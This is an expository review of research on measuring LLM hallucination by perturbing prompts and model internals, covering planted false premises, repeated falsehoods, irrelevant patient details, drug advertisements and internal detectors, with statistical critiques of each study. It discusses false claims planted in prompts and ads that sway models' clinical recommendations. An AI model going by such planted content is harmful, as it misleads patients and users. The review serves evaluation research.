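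A tester can separate these explanations in the Curie example with three prompts. The first is a direct question about whether Curie won a Nobel Prize in Medicine. The second includes the false prize and a question about her age, and the third adds a warning that the prompt may contain mistakes. A model that answers yes to the first prompt lacks the correct fact. If it answers no but still gives 40 for the second, it has the fact but doesn't use it. If the warning then changes the answer to 44, the model was probably deferring to the user or treating the prompt as authoritative. Telling those two apart requires an instruction that specifies whether the question is about the real Curie or the one in the prompt.

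### Repeating the falsehood

A tester could also try to make the false detail more persuasive by repeating it. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that under some conditions this is not guaranteed to work, however many times the assertion appears. They study prompts that contain a question, N identical copies of an assertion and a cue for the answer.

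The proof depends on how attention combines information. For each token, attention takes a weighted average over the tokens before it:

> attention output = (sum of weight × information) / (sum of weights)

Each extra copy of the assertion adds to both sums, but their ratio approaches a fixed value, much as the average of a repeating list of numbers does. Hu and colleagues show this for the first layer and then extend the argument to each later layer. The next-token probabilities therefore also approach a limit as N grows.

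Whether repetition changes the answer depends on that limit. Suppose a model starts with a lead of 2 logits for 44 over 40 in the Curie question, and N copies of the false sentence reduce the lead by 3N/(N + 4). The lead falls to 1.4 after one copy and to 0 after eight, so the ninth copy changes the answer. If the reduction is only N/(N + 4), it can never reach 1. The lead stays above 1 and the model keeps answering 44 however often the sentence appears. (These numbers are invented to show the pattern.)

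Hu and colleagues report that when a planted sentence was repeated, some models changed their answers almost immediately and others only after many repetitions. Some stopped responding after a few repetitions, and some never changed their answers. The pattern varied with both the question and the model. A test that plants a sentence only once can therefore miss a weakness that ten copies would expose.

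The proof assumes an unlimited context window and a particular kind of positional encoding, among other conditions. It covers only exact repetition within one prompt, so the limit does not apply when a user offers new arguments or invents a second source for the false claim.

### Prompts that fuse unrelated ideas

Some prompts mislead by implying a false premise without stating it. Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked six models how to begin building a scientific method of prediction that fuses the periodic table with tarot cards. The request assumes that such a method could be scientific. A control prompt instead asked the models to compare the two subjects.

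OpenAI's o3 model then scored each answer from 0, for entirely factual, to 10, for pure hallucination or speculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers included the objection that tarot is not scientifically testable, and they scored 2 or 3. In the examples Sato discusses, o3's own answer scored 6, those from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 7, DeepSeek's scored 8 and DeepSeek-R1's scored 9. DeepSeek's answer paired cards with chemical elements, such as The Fool with hydrogen.

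Answers to the control prompt scored significantly lower, and so did answers to a prompt about combining two subjects that fit together naturally, traditional crafts and aperiodic tilings (patterns that cover a surface without repeating regularly). Sato concludes that fusing incompatible ideas causes hallucination, while merely mentioning or combining two ideas does not.

The scores are weak evidence for this because the judge, o3, was also one of the six models tested and so graded its own answers. It was also given only the answer, without the user's request, and had to check for both hallucination and speculation. A model asked to invent a framework has to speculate, but the judge could not take that request into account. Pairing The Fool with hydrogen is a proposal, so it isn't true or false the way a historical claim is. But DeepSeek also stated that many tarot cards already have links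 to alchemy, which a tester could check against a reference book.

The comparison with the control has a similar problem. The fusion prompt asks for a new theory, while the control asks for an analysis of similarities and differences, so the control would probably produce less speculation whether or not fusion causes hallucination. A closer control would ask for a new theory that combines two compatible subjects. The tiling prompt is only partly suitable, because it asks about technical factors in making a product.

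Sato also collected only three answers to the tarot prompt from each model, had o3 score each one five times, and treated the results as 15 observations. Scoring the same answer again measures how consistent the judge is, but not how the model would answer another time. The gap between DeepSeek and DeepSeek-R1 had a p-value of about 0.048 even with this inflated sample, so it could easily be chance.

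### Details that are true but irrelevant

An irrelevant detail, such as Curie's birth in Warsaw, gives the model nothing to correct and should simply leave the answer unchanged.

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested this with 50 synthetic patient profiles. Each profile had 15 clinically relevant features, such as the current diagnosis and hours of sleep. The researchers added up to 50 irrelevant ones in random batches of five, including eye color, favorite season and whether the patient likes chocolate. Four models estimated the patient's risk of needing hospital treatment under four prompt styles, with five runs for each combination. Each profile had 11 versions, which made 44,000 runs in total.

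They measured instability as the distance between two averages:

> instability = |average score with added details − average score without them|

This measure is above zero even if the details have no effect. Suppose a model's score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two averages of five runs will typically differ by about 0.5 points. Panda and colleagues found that instability rose most with the first five details for every model, and take this to mean that a little irrelevant information causes most of the instability. But the original profile's distance from itself is zero by definition, so the first increase includes all the background variation. A second set of runs on the original profile, like the same-order control, would have shown how much of that increase was noise.

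The change as more details are added is better evidence, because constant noise wouldn't produce a trend. Panda and colleagues tested for a trend in each of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, using a p-value threshold of about 0.004 to allow for multiple tests. Eight combinations met the threshold.

| Model | Prompt styles with a significant trend |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 4 |
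| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 4 |

These results support the conclusion that some models are sensitive to added details and that the wording of the task matters, but not the paper's statement that instability rose significantly across all models and prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, showed a clear trend with a neutral prompt but none with a prompt that asked for formal, logical reasoning. A p-value also doesn't measure how far the scores moved, so a significant trend could be too small to affect a decision about a patient.

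The models' explanations give some idea of how these details affected the scores. One response added 0.5 to the risk score because the patient had a driving licence, which it described as a potential barrier to care. Others subtracted 0.5 for being bilingual, 0.2 for donating blood and 0.1 for picking up litter. The size and even the direction of these adjustments varied between patients. Panda and colleagues caution that the stated weights may not reflect what determined the score. Some prompts also required the contributions to add up exactly to the total, which may have led the models to assign a number to every detail.

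Some of the added details may be relevant. A psychiatrist might reasonably ask about exercise, relationship status or skipping breakfast, all of which are on the list, so a model that adjusts its estimate slightly for a patient who never exercises hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Details such as eye color and birth month would make a stricter test.

Demographic labels raise the same question with more serious consequences. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each case once with each of 32 sociodemographic labels and once with no label, without changing the medical content. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases, while GPT-4o had done so in about 41% to 73% for comparable groups. Some labels can be medically relevant to some conditions, but if every patient with a given label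 gets the same recommendation regardless of why they came to the emergency department, the model is not using the details of the case for that decision.

Someone may have a financial reason to add an irrelevant detail, such as an advertisement, to a prompt. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The drug was already a common choice, so many of the changed answers may have been medically acceptable. Comparing answers with and without the advertisement revealed an effect that a count of false statements could have missed.

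## Reading the effect of a perturbation inside the model

A tester who can run the model directly can measure effects of a perturbation that are too small to change the answer, such as a drop in the answer's probability. Someone who sees only the model's text can detect an effect only when the answer changes.

The tester can also compare hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A gradient measures how sensitive a result, such as the probability of the answer, is to a small change in each input number or each of the model's weights (its learned parameters).

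Direct access also allows finer perturbations. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding, and adding random noise to those numbers blurs the word without replacing it with another.

### Blurring the subject of a question

Perturbing Marie Curie's name inside a model should change an answer based on what the model learned about her, but should have little effect on an answer that would have been much the same for anyone. In *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build SHINE, a detector that sorts answers into three types. An aligned answer agrees with what the model learned, a misaligned answer contradicts it, and a fabricated answer is about something the model learned nothing about.

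SHINE keeps the model's answer fixed and adds noise to the subject's name wherever it appears in the question or the answer. It then recalculates the probability of every possible token at each point in the answer. The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. Suppose a model asked for Curie's birth year gives 1867 a probability of 0.9 and 1876 a probability of 0.1. If noise changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, the shift is

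> 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.79.

A model that is guessing might go from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.45 and 0.55, a shift of only 0.005.

In a first experiment, Lee and colleagues measured 36 answers from Llama 2 13B, 12 of each type.

| Type of answer | Average shift | Average change in the probability of the answer's own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.92 | −0.16 |
| Misaligned | 1.36 | +0.03 |
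| Fabricated | 0.21 | −0.03 |

The noise shifted fabricated answers least. The size of the shift doesn't separate aligned answers from misaligned ones, so SHINE also checks whether the noise makes the answer more or less likely. One misaligned answer stated that the medicine Mucinex treats fever and toothaches, and adding noise to the name made those wrong words more likely.

The full method finds the names automatically and labels an answer as fabricated if its shift is below a threshold. It labels each remaining answer as misaligned if the answer's probability clearly rises and aligned if it falls. SHINE passes unclear cases to SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples.

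On questions about real and made-up things, SHINE correctly classified 83.7% of Llama 2's answers as faithful or hallucinated, compared with 76.7% for the best of seven other methods. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, it led by less than half a percentage point on the same kind of question. On TriviaQA, it beat SelfCheckGPT by less than one point on each of four models. Each model had fewer than 300 test questions, so those TriviaQA gaps could easily be due to chance.

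SHINE caught one error that repeated sampling missed. When asked which tennis number one is the daughter of Melanie Molitor, Llama 2 answered "Serena Williams" all ten times, though the right answer is Martina Hingis. The shift was only 0.04, far below the threshold of about 1.

The fabricated answers in the first experiment were all about things that don't exist, so a small shift may indicate an unfamiliar name rather than an invented answer. When a model invents something about a famous person, the name is familiar but the answer is still invented. "Aligned" also means consistent with what the model has learned, which may be false. If the model learned a common misconception about the subject, blurring the name should disturb that answer just as it disturbs a true one.

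### Training truthful answers to move more

In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) also expect hidden states to change more for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones, but they train their detector to produce that difference. Their method, Sample-Specific Prompting, adds a sentence after the model's answer, then asks whether the answer is true. The model writes this sentence, with instructions to change the tone but not the meaning. A small trained network adjusts the sentence's embeddings for each question. A second network, the encoder, transforms the model's hidden states to make the sentence's effect easier to see.

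If c is the cosine similarity between the encoded hidden states with and without the added sentence, the training penalty is

> max(0, c − 0.3) for a truthful answer, and max(0, 0.7 − c) for a hallucinated one.

At a similarity of 0.8, a truthful answer gets a penalty of 0.5 and a hallucinated one gets none. At 0.2, the penalties are reversed. Training therefore pushes similarity down for truthful answers and up for hallucinated ones.

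With only 100 labelled answers for training, Sample-Specific Prompting reached an average AUROC of 0.754 on Llama 3 8B across four datasets. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on unperturbed hidden states, reached 0.717. On CoQA, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.787, higher than Sample-Specific Prompting's 0.750.

Removing the encoder lowered the average to 0.658, so much of the separation comes from training. The full detector's score is therefore weak evidence that truthful answers naturally move more.

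### Asking slightly different versions of the model

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, perturb the model instead of the question. They add small random numbers to the activations (intermediate results) in roughly the top third of its layers. The noise differs between answers but stays the same for every token within an answer, so in effect each answer comes from a slightly different model. If ten such models give the same answer, that answer doesn't depend on the exact values of the weights.

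They measure disagreement with the entropy of the final answers,

> entropy = −(sum of p ln p),

where p is the share of runs that gave each answer. If eight of ten runs answer 44 to the Curie question and two answer 36, the entropy is 0.50. If all ten agree, it is 0. High entropy is the warning sign.

Compared with ordinary repeated sampling at the same temperature, the noise raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07 on GSM8K and by at most 0.02 on TriviaQA, across six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that GSM8K benefits more because its answers involve several reasoning steps, and uncertainty can build up across them.

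They also combined the noise with shuffling the order of the worked examples before each question. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B with ten answers per question.

| Perturbation | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sampling only) | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.774 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.783 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 0.728 | 0.785 |
| Both | 0.828 | 0.730 | 0.792 |

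Noise helped much more than shuffling on GSM8K and about as much on TriviaQA. Adding shuffling to the noise brought little further gain.

### Why a large response can be good or bad

A large response is a good sign in SHINE's first test but a bad sign in noise injection, because only SHINE's test removes information from the question. Blurring "Marie Curie" removes what the answer 1867 depends on, so a model that knows the date should become less sure of it. Adding noise to the activations leaves the question intact, so the model should still give the date if it knows it.

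Sample-Specific Prompting doesn't fit this pattern, because its added sentence leaves the question intact but moves truthful answers more than hallucinated ones. Luo and colleagues argue that the sentence obscures the evidence behind a correct answer, while a hallucinated answer has little evidence to obscure. Training is a safer explanation, since the penalty used in training directly favors this result. With the labels swapped, the same networks might learn to move hallucinated answers more.

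### Removing parts of the prompt in two stages

In some tests, the size of a perturbation's effect is almost unrelated to whether the model's answer is right. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose between two scientists, then blanked out one phrase of the question, such as the name of an award. The difference between the two candidates' log probabilities per token changed by an average of 0.50 when the model's answer had been right and 0.45 when it had been wrong. Blanking out a nearby phrase of the same length had almost no effect.

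Tong and colleagues attribute this to different phrases pulling the model towards different answers. In one example, the model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, and the second rules out Clapton, yet the model chose him. They suggest that the model associates the record label more strongly with Clapton, and that this association outweighed the second clue.

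A test on 91 wrong answers supports this account. In each question, one phrase favoured the wrong answer and another favoured the right one. Blanking out the phrase that favoured the wrong answer raised the share of right answers from 37.9% to 52.4%, and blanking out the other lowered it to 15.4%.

The detector, published in September 2026, looks at what happens after the most influential phrase is gone:

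1. It divides the prompt into two-word pieces and blanks out each in turn by replacing its embeddings with an average embedding. Each time, it measures the change in the balance between the model's answer and an alternative answer.
2. It deletes the piece with the largest effect and repeats the measurements on the shorter prompt.

If the original answer was wrong, deleting the misleading phrase should correct the model's answer, and the clue to the right answer should have a strong effect in the second stage. If the original answer was right, deleting the decisive clue should make the model's answer uncertain, and no other phrase should have much effect. A classifier trained on labelled answers combines the measurements from both stages with the model's hidden states.

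| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts the model knows | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |

These AUROC figures range from about 0.91 to 0.95 for Llama on the first three datasets, but only from 0.74 to 0.76 for all three models on GSM8K. Tong and colleagues' explanation is that an arithmetic error can arise anywhere in a chain of steps, so there may be no single misleading phrase to remove. For Llama on GSM8K, SelfCheckGPT did better than span removal, with an AUROC of 0.790.

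Tong and colleagues' own classification of errors doesn't fit this explanation well. They attribute 47.1% of the GSM8K errors to distraction by something in the prompt, which the method was designed to catch, but only 11.2% of the TriviaQA errors. If distraction explained the detector's success, the detector should have done better on GSM8K than on TriviaQA. They caution that the percentages aren't strictly comparable between datasets, because they assigned the labels differently in each.

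The test format may explain part of the gap. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, the model chose between a right and a wrong candidate, so the detector always had the right answer to compare, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary use. In a related test, Tong and colleagues removed the alternative answer. Llama's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.965 to 0.896, and Qwen's on DROP fell from 0.907 to 0.728, but Llama and Mistral did slightly better on GSM8K.

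Some of the signal is present before any phrases are removed. On ScientistQA, unperturbed hidden states alone gave an AUROC of 0.894 for Llama, and adding the changes in hidden states caused by the perturbations raised it to 0.910. The gain was larger for Qwen, from 0.762 to 0.853.

### Gradients and persistent errors

A persistent error has a high probability and recurs across repeated samples, so neither measure distinguishes it from a fact. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) look for a difference in how the model stores persistent errors and facts.

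Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a penalty. The penalty can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights, and training ends in a valley. Liew and colleagues propose that a fact learned in many contexts sits in a wide valley and a memorised error in a narrow one. Both valleys can be equally deep, so the model can be equally confident in the fact and the error, but a small change to the weights raises the penalty much faster in the narrow valley.

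The method estimates the shape of the valley by adding noise to the question's embeddings. Measuring the shape directly would take a lot of computation because it requires changing the weights in many directions. The method assumes that a small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in the weights. For example, if a weight of 2 acts on an input of 3, the result is 6. Raising the input to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising the weight to 2.2. Liew and colleagues prove a version of this equivalence for the multiplications in the model's last layer and claim it only as an approximation for small changes.

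The method then picks out the name or other key entity in the model's answer. It computes the gradient of the penalty for those tokens with respect to the weights of the last layer, once with the clean question and once with the noisy one:

> score = length of the clean gradient × (1 − cosine similarity between the two gradients)

A high score suggests hallucination. In one example, Llama 3 8B was asked for the world's first teletext service and answered Oracle instead of Ceefax. That answer scored 87.3, while its correct answer that the troposphere is the lowest level of the atmosphere scored 19.5.

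To test the method on persistent errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept the questions with highly consistent answers. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best of six other detectors on each dataset.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B: gradients | Llama 2 7B: best other | Llama 3 8B: gradients | Llama 3 8B: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
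| TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.737 | 0.622 | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.702 | 0.675 | 0.766 | 0.761 |

The method scored highest in every comparison, but its lead was clear only on SQuAD. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the next-best detector relies on disagreement between sampled answers. It could not have reached 0.761 if those answers had all agreed, so some of these errors were probably less persistent than the selection was meant to ensure.

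The results also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. They judged each answer by how close its meaning was to that of a reference answer. In a broader test that included all questions, the gradient method came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset under this measure, but in only 6 when they counted shared words instead. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One published example of a persistent error is the answer "GED" to a question about the certificate that people often earn after high school. The reference answer is an elementary school certificate.

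#### Does the theory explain the score?

The proof requires small noise, but the default noise was about 8 times as large as the embeddings for Llama 2, 14 times for Llama 3 and 47 times for Mistral 7B. Noise that large obscures the question, so the approximation can't justify the main results. Reducing the noise a hundredfold brought it to about 8% of the embeddings' size for Llama 2 and 14% for Llama 3. AUROC on all questions then rose on all three datasets for both models, so the detector works without such large noise.

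The theory and the score also have a more basic mismatch. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient for the clean question is zero. The score is multiplied by the length of that gradient, so every score would be zero if the assumption held exactly.

The model's confidence in its answer may explain part of the signal. With the usual training penalty, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the answer approaches 1, so an answer with a probability of 0.85 tends to have a larger gradient than one with 0.999. Liew and colleagues measured the valleys directly for 50 facts and 50 persistent errors and found them 2.5 times as sharp for the errors on average. However, they required only that each answer have a probability above 0.8, so the two groups may have differed in confidence. Comparing facts and errors with equal probabilities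 would show how much the valley's shape adds beyond confidence.

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that rare facts are a further difficulty. A model may have memorised a true but obscure fact from a few examples, and that fact would also be in a narrow valley. They consider the resulting false alarms acceptable where errors have serious consequences, but a user asking about obscure subjects would lose many correct answers.

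### Cost, access and transfer to new data

All five methods need access to a model's internal workings, which companies generally don't offer through their online services. Sampling answers to paraphrased prompts needs only text. The developers of closed models could use the internal methods on their own systems, but none of the five studies tested its detector on a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

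| Method | Work for each question | Use of labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| SHINE | Ten noisy runs per test, plus repeated sampling if the result is unclear | To set thresholds |
| Sample-Specific Prompting | One generated sentence and two runs | To train two small networks |
| Noise injection | Ten complete answers | To choose the amount of noise |
| Two-stage span removal | About 76 scored versions of the text | To train a classifier |
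| Gradient sensitivity | Two forward runs and two gradient calculations | None for the score, but a user needs some to set a threshold |

Scoring an existing answer takes much less time than generating a new one. SHINE's second test took less than 2 seconds per question, while SelfCheckGPT took 60 on the same hardware. Two-stage removal took 2.7 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and using the model's attention to preselect promising phrases cut that to 1.7 seconds, usually with little loss of AUROC. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, the gradient method took about twice as long as detectors that only run the model forwards.

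Labelled data can be a greater obstacle than computing time, because a trained detector may learn features of one dataset that don't carry over to another. Luo and colleagues trained their detector on TriviaQA and applied it without retraining to TyDiQA, a reading comprehension dataset. Its AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.740 after training on TyDiQA itself. For Llama 2, SHINE's threshold for fabricated answers was also stable across two datasets, at 0.99 and 1.01.

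Tong and colleagues trained detectors on questions about scientists and tested them on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. AUROC was 0.931 for Llama and about 0.85 for Mistral and Qwen. This is a fairly easy transfer, because the new questions had the same two-candidate format and covered only candidates the model knew. When they trained on TriviaQA and tested on DROP, the average AUROC across the three models was 0.72, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for detectors trained on DROP.

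Perturbation seems to help most when the data change. For Qwen, unperturbed hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.627 on the athletes, musicians and buildings, and adding the effects of perturbation raised it to 0.829.

How researchers split their data can hide a failure to transfer. ScientistQA has several questions about each person. When Tong and colleagues allowed questions about the same person in both the training and test sets, the AUROC of a classifier that used only Llama's unperturbed hidden states rose from 0.77 to 0.90. The AUROC of two-stage removal rose only from 0.91 to 0.92.

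## What reordering and adversarial inputs reveal about confidence

Most users can't read a model's hidden states. They see its answers and, if they ask, its stated confidence. It seems reasonable to trust an answer more if it stays the same when the prompt changes, but a model can also repeat an error.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

A model's overall accuracy can stay almost constant while its answers to individual questions change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call this prompt multiplicity in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They tested 16 open-weight models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options 20 times, reordered or redrew the worked examples 50 times, or paraphrased the text 10 times.

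They use two measures, ambiguity and self-consistency. Ambiguity is another name for the flip rate. Self-consistency applies to a single question and is the chance that two randomly drawn prompts produce the same choice. Suppose 18 of 20 shuffles of the Curie options produce 44 and the other two produce 43. If the same shuffle can be drawn twice, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but the question still counts in full towards ambiguity.

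The table gives some of the results. Med-HALT contains medical questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and FEVER and True-False contain statements to be judged for truth.

| Model and benchmark | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between prompts | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat, Med-HALT | 34.84% | 0.42 points | 60.54% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.55% | 0.23 points | 31.03% |
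| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.34% | 0.75 points | 17.14% |
| Bloom 7.1B, FEVER | 50.03% | 0.06 points | 0.61% |
| Bloom 7.1B, True-False | 50.22% | 2.85 points | 100.00% |

On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy barely varied between shuffles, but the model changed its answer on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was almost equally accurate but changed its answer on only half as many.

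If many answers change independently, the changes should largely cancel out and accuracy should stay steady. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and on 6,000 of them each new prompt is as likely to produce a right answer as a wrong one. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of √(6,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 39, which is 0.39 percentage points of accuracy.

The two Bloom results show that a model's stability can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Bloom scored about 50% on both FEVER and True-False, no better than chance. It almost never changed its verdict on FEVER, probably because it gave nearly every statement the same verdict, but on True-False it changed its verdict on every statement at least once.

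Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in free-text answers. They turned off random sampling, so a changed answer had to come from the paraphrase. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy was 16.9% both with the original wording and when they took the most common result across wordings, but those two results differed on 23.1% of the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two measures, while 29.7% of the questions produced at least two different results.

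On these two datasets, the possible results were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so the figures count changes between answering and abstaining, but not changes from one wrong answer to another. Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1% of SimpleQA questions right, yet its results varied between wordings on 47.2% of the questions. Most of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, so the wording often determined whether the model answered at all.

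Faghih and colleagues also asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven got more questions right, and the paper presents paraphrasing as a way to recover knowledge the models already have. Most of the six also gave many more wrong answers because they abstained less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o instead abstained more often, and its share rose from 45% to 49%.

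### Unstable errors and repeated errors

Ganesh and colleagues treat a question as consistent if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. They separate consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones and label everything else "randomness", even if the benchmark's standard prompt produced the right answer. They summarise accuracy on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT as 25% to 30%, with consistently correct answers at only 15% to 20%.

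In one Med-HALT question, the model has to choose a drug for a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. On the standard prompt, Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version both wrongly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. When the options were reordered, Llama 3 8B switched between drugs, while the Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline. Asking again with the options reordered might therefore help someone notice Llama 3 8B's error, but it would make the Instruct version's dangerous answer look more reliable.

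Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, and many on Med-HALT were not. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. This difference is plausible because TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to reflect popular myths. However, the tests also differed. The researchers shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, whereas on TruthfulQA they only reordered six worked examples before the question, which may disturb the model less.

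Some of the randomness on Med-HALT also comes from the benchmark itself. One question asks for the size of "the following lesion" but includes no picture, so the model could only guess, and it alternated between four answers.

Measuring only consistency can make an improvement look like a setback. When Ganesh and colleagues added a search system that supplied documents, more answers became consistently right, but many consistent errors became inconsistent ones. In one case, a model had almost always said that a bar owner retired in 1992. With search, some paraphrases of the prompt retrieved a document with the correct year, 1989, but others didn't. Self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45 because the model was now right some of the time.

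### Common detectors and consistency

If hallucination detectors respond mainly to a model's uncertainty, they should separate consistent answers from inconsistent ones better than they separate right answers from wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with four simple detectors:

- the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted for its length
- the entropy of the probabilities across all the options
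- the similarity between the model's hidden states with and without the answer
- the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

For each of the 16 models, the researchers averaged a detector's scores over the right answers and over the wrong ones. They compared the 16 pairs of averages with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether paired differences tend to fall on one side of zero. They then repeated the test to compare consistent answers with inconsistent ones. The table shows how many detectors had a p-value below 0.05.

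| Benchmark | Right against wrong | Consistent against inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR (continuing Wikipedia passages) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The detectors tracked consistency in 11 of 12 tests and correctness in 6. The paper's conclusion that they detect consistency instead of correctness is therefore too strong, except on TruthfulQA, where most errors were persistent. This exception fits the result of Tan and colleagues, whose agreement-based detectors did about as well as chance on persistent errors.

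Averaging also hides how well a detector works in practice. A small difference in the same direction for all 16 models gives a very low p-value even if the detector is nearly useless on a single answer, and a detector that works well for half the models may not reach significance. The published p-values don't show the direction of the difference either, so a significant result could mean that a detector rated right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. AUROC for each model would have shown how well the detector separates right answers from wrong ones, and in which direction.

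When the researchers lowered the consistency threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, one p-value in the comparison of right and wrong answers rose from 0.001 to 0.176. The threshold should not affect that comparison, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

The models date from 2021 to 2024, the tests covered only multiple-choice questions, and the detectors were basic. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that more complex methods might behave differently. One such method, the gradient method described earlier, was designed for persistent errors.

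### Stable and wrong in a gene-selection task

Newer models can also be stable and wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene measurements and asked them to select genes by statistical significance. The table included statistics already calculated by DESeq2, a standard program, so it determined the right selection. Each model answered each prompt ten times.

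Riasat compared selections using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of 20 that share five genes contain 35 different genes in total, so the index is 5/35, or 0.14. The table shows each model's agreement with the reference.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly significant genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
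| All borderline genes | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the last task, each model selected the same genes in all ten runs. Repeating the task therefore could not show that Gemini's list was perfect while GPT-5.2's matched the reference on only about five genes.

Rewording the request would not have exposed every failure either. Riasat compared two versions of a ranking prompt, and Claude made identical selections under both. Gemini's selections had an overlap of only 0.08, but one version emphasised significance and the other effect size, so different lists may have been reasonable.

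Claude's scores may reflect a technical problem. In a separate check, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, which could happen if the table never reached the model in a usable form. The study also used a single dataset and repeated prompts without shuffling the table's rows. It shows that stable answers can be badly wrong, but not how often.

### Stated confidence and the order of evidence

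Paruchuri and colleagues tested whether stated confidence warns of the order effects they had measured in FACET-PROBE. They gave seven models medical questions from MedXpertQA with one passage of evidence per turn. After each of three passages, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and in a fourth turn it gave its final answer. They then calculated

> mismatch = flip rate − (1 − confidence after the third passage).

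A model's confidence of 0.90 implies a 10% risk of error. If its answers change on 40% of questions across six orders of the same details, the mismatch between the two rates is 30 percentage points. The measured mismatch ranged from 8.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.1 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. It tended to be smaller for more capable models, with a rank correlation of −0.57, though seven models are too few to establish a trend.

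Paruchuri and colleagues conclude that stated confidence understates the risk from reordering. But much of the mismatch may come from how they count, because the confidence refers to one answer and the flip rate to six. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time under each order, independently, and correctly states a confidence of 0.90. The chance that all six answers are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so its answers change on about 47% of questions. That is 37 points above the 10% error rate implied by its stated confidence, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

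With a true and stated confidence of 0.70, the same calculation gives 58 points, close to the maximum. Only ChatGPT 5.4-mini's mismatch is larger. Answers to the same question are not independent, so counting probably explains less of the mismatch than this example suggests. A fairer test would ask the model for its confidence under every order and compare it with the share of those answers that are right.

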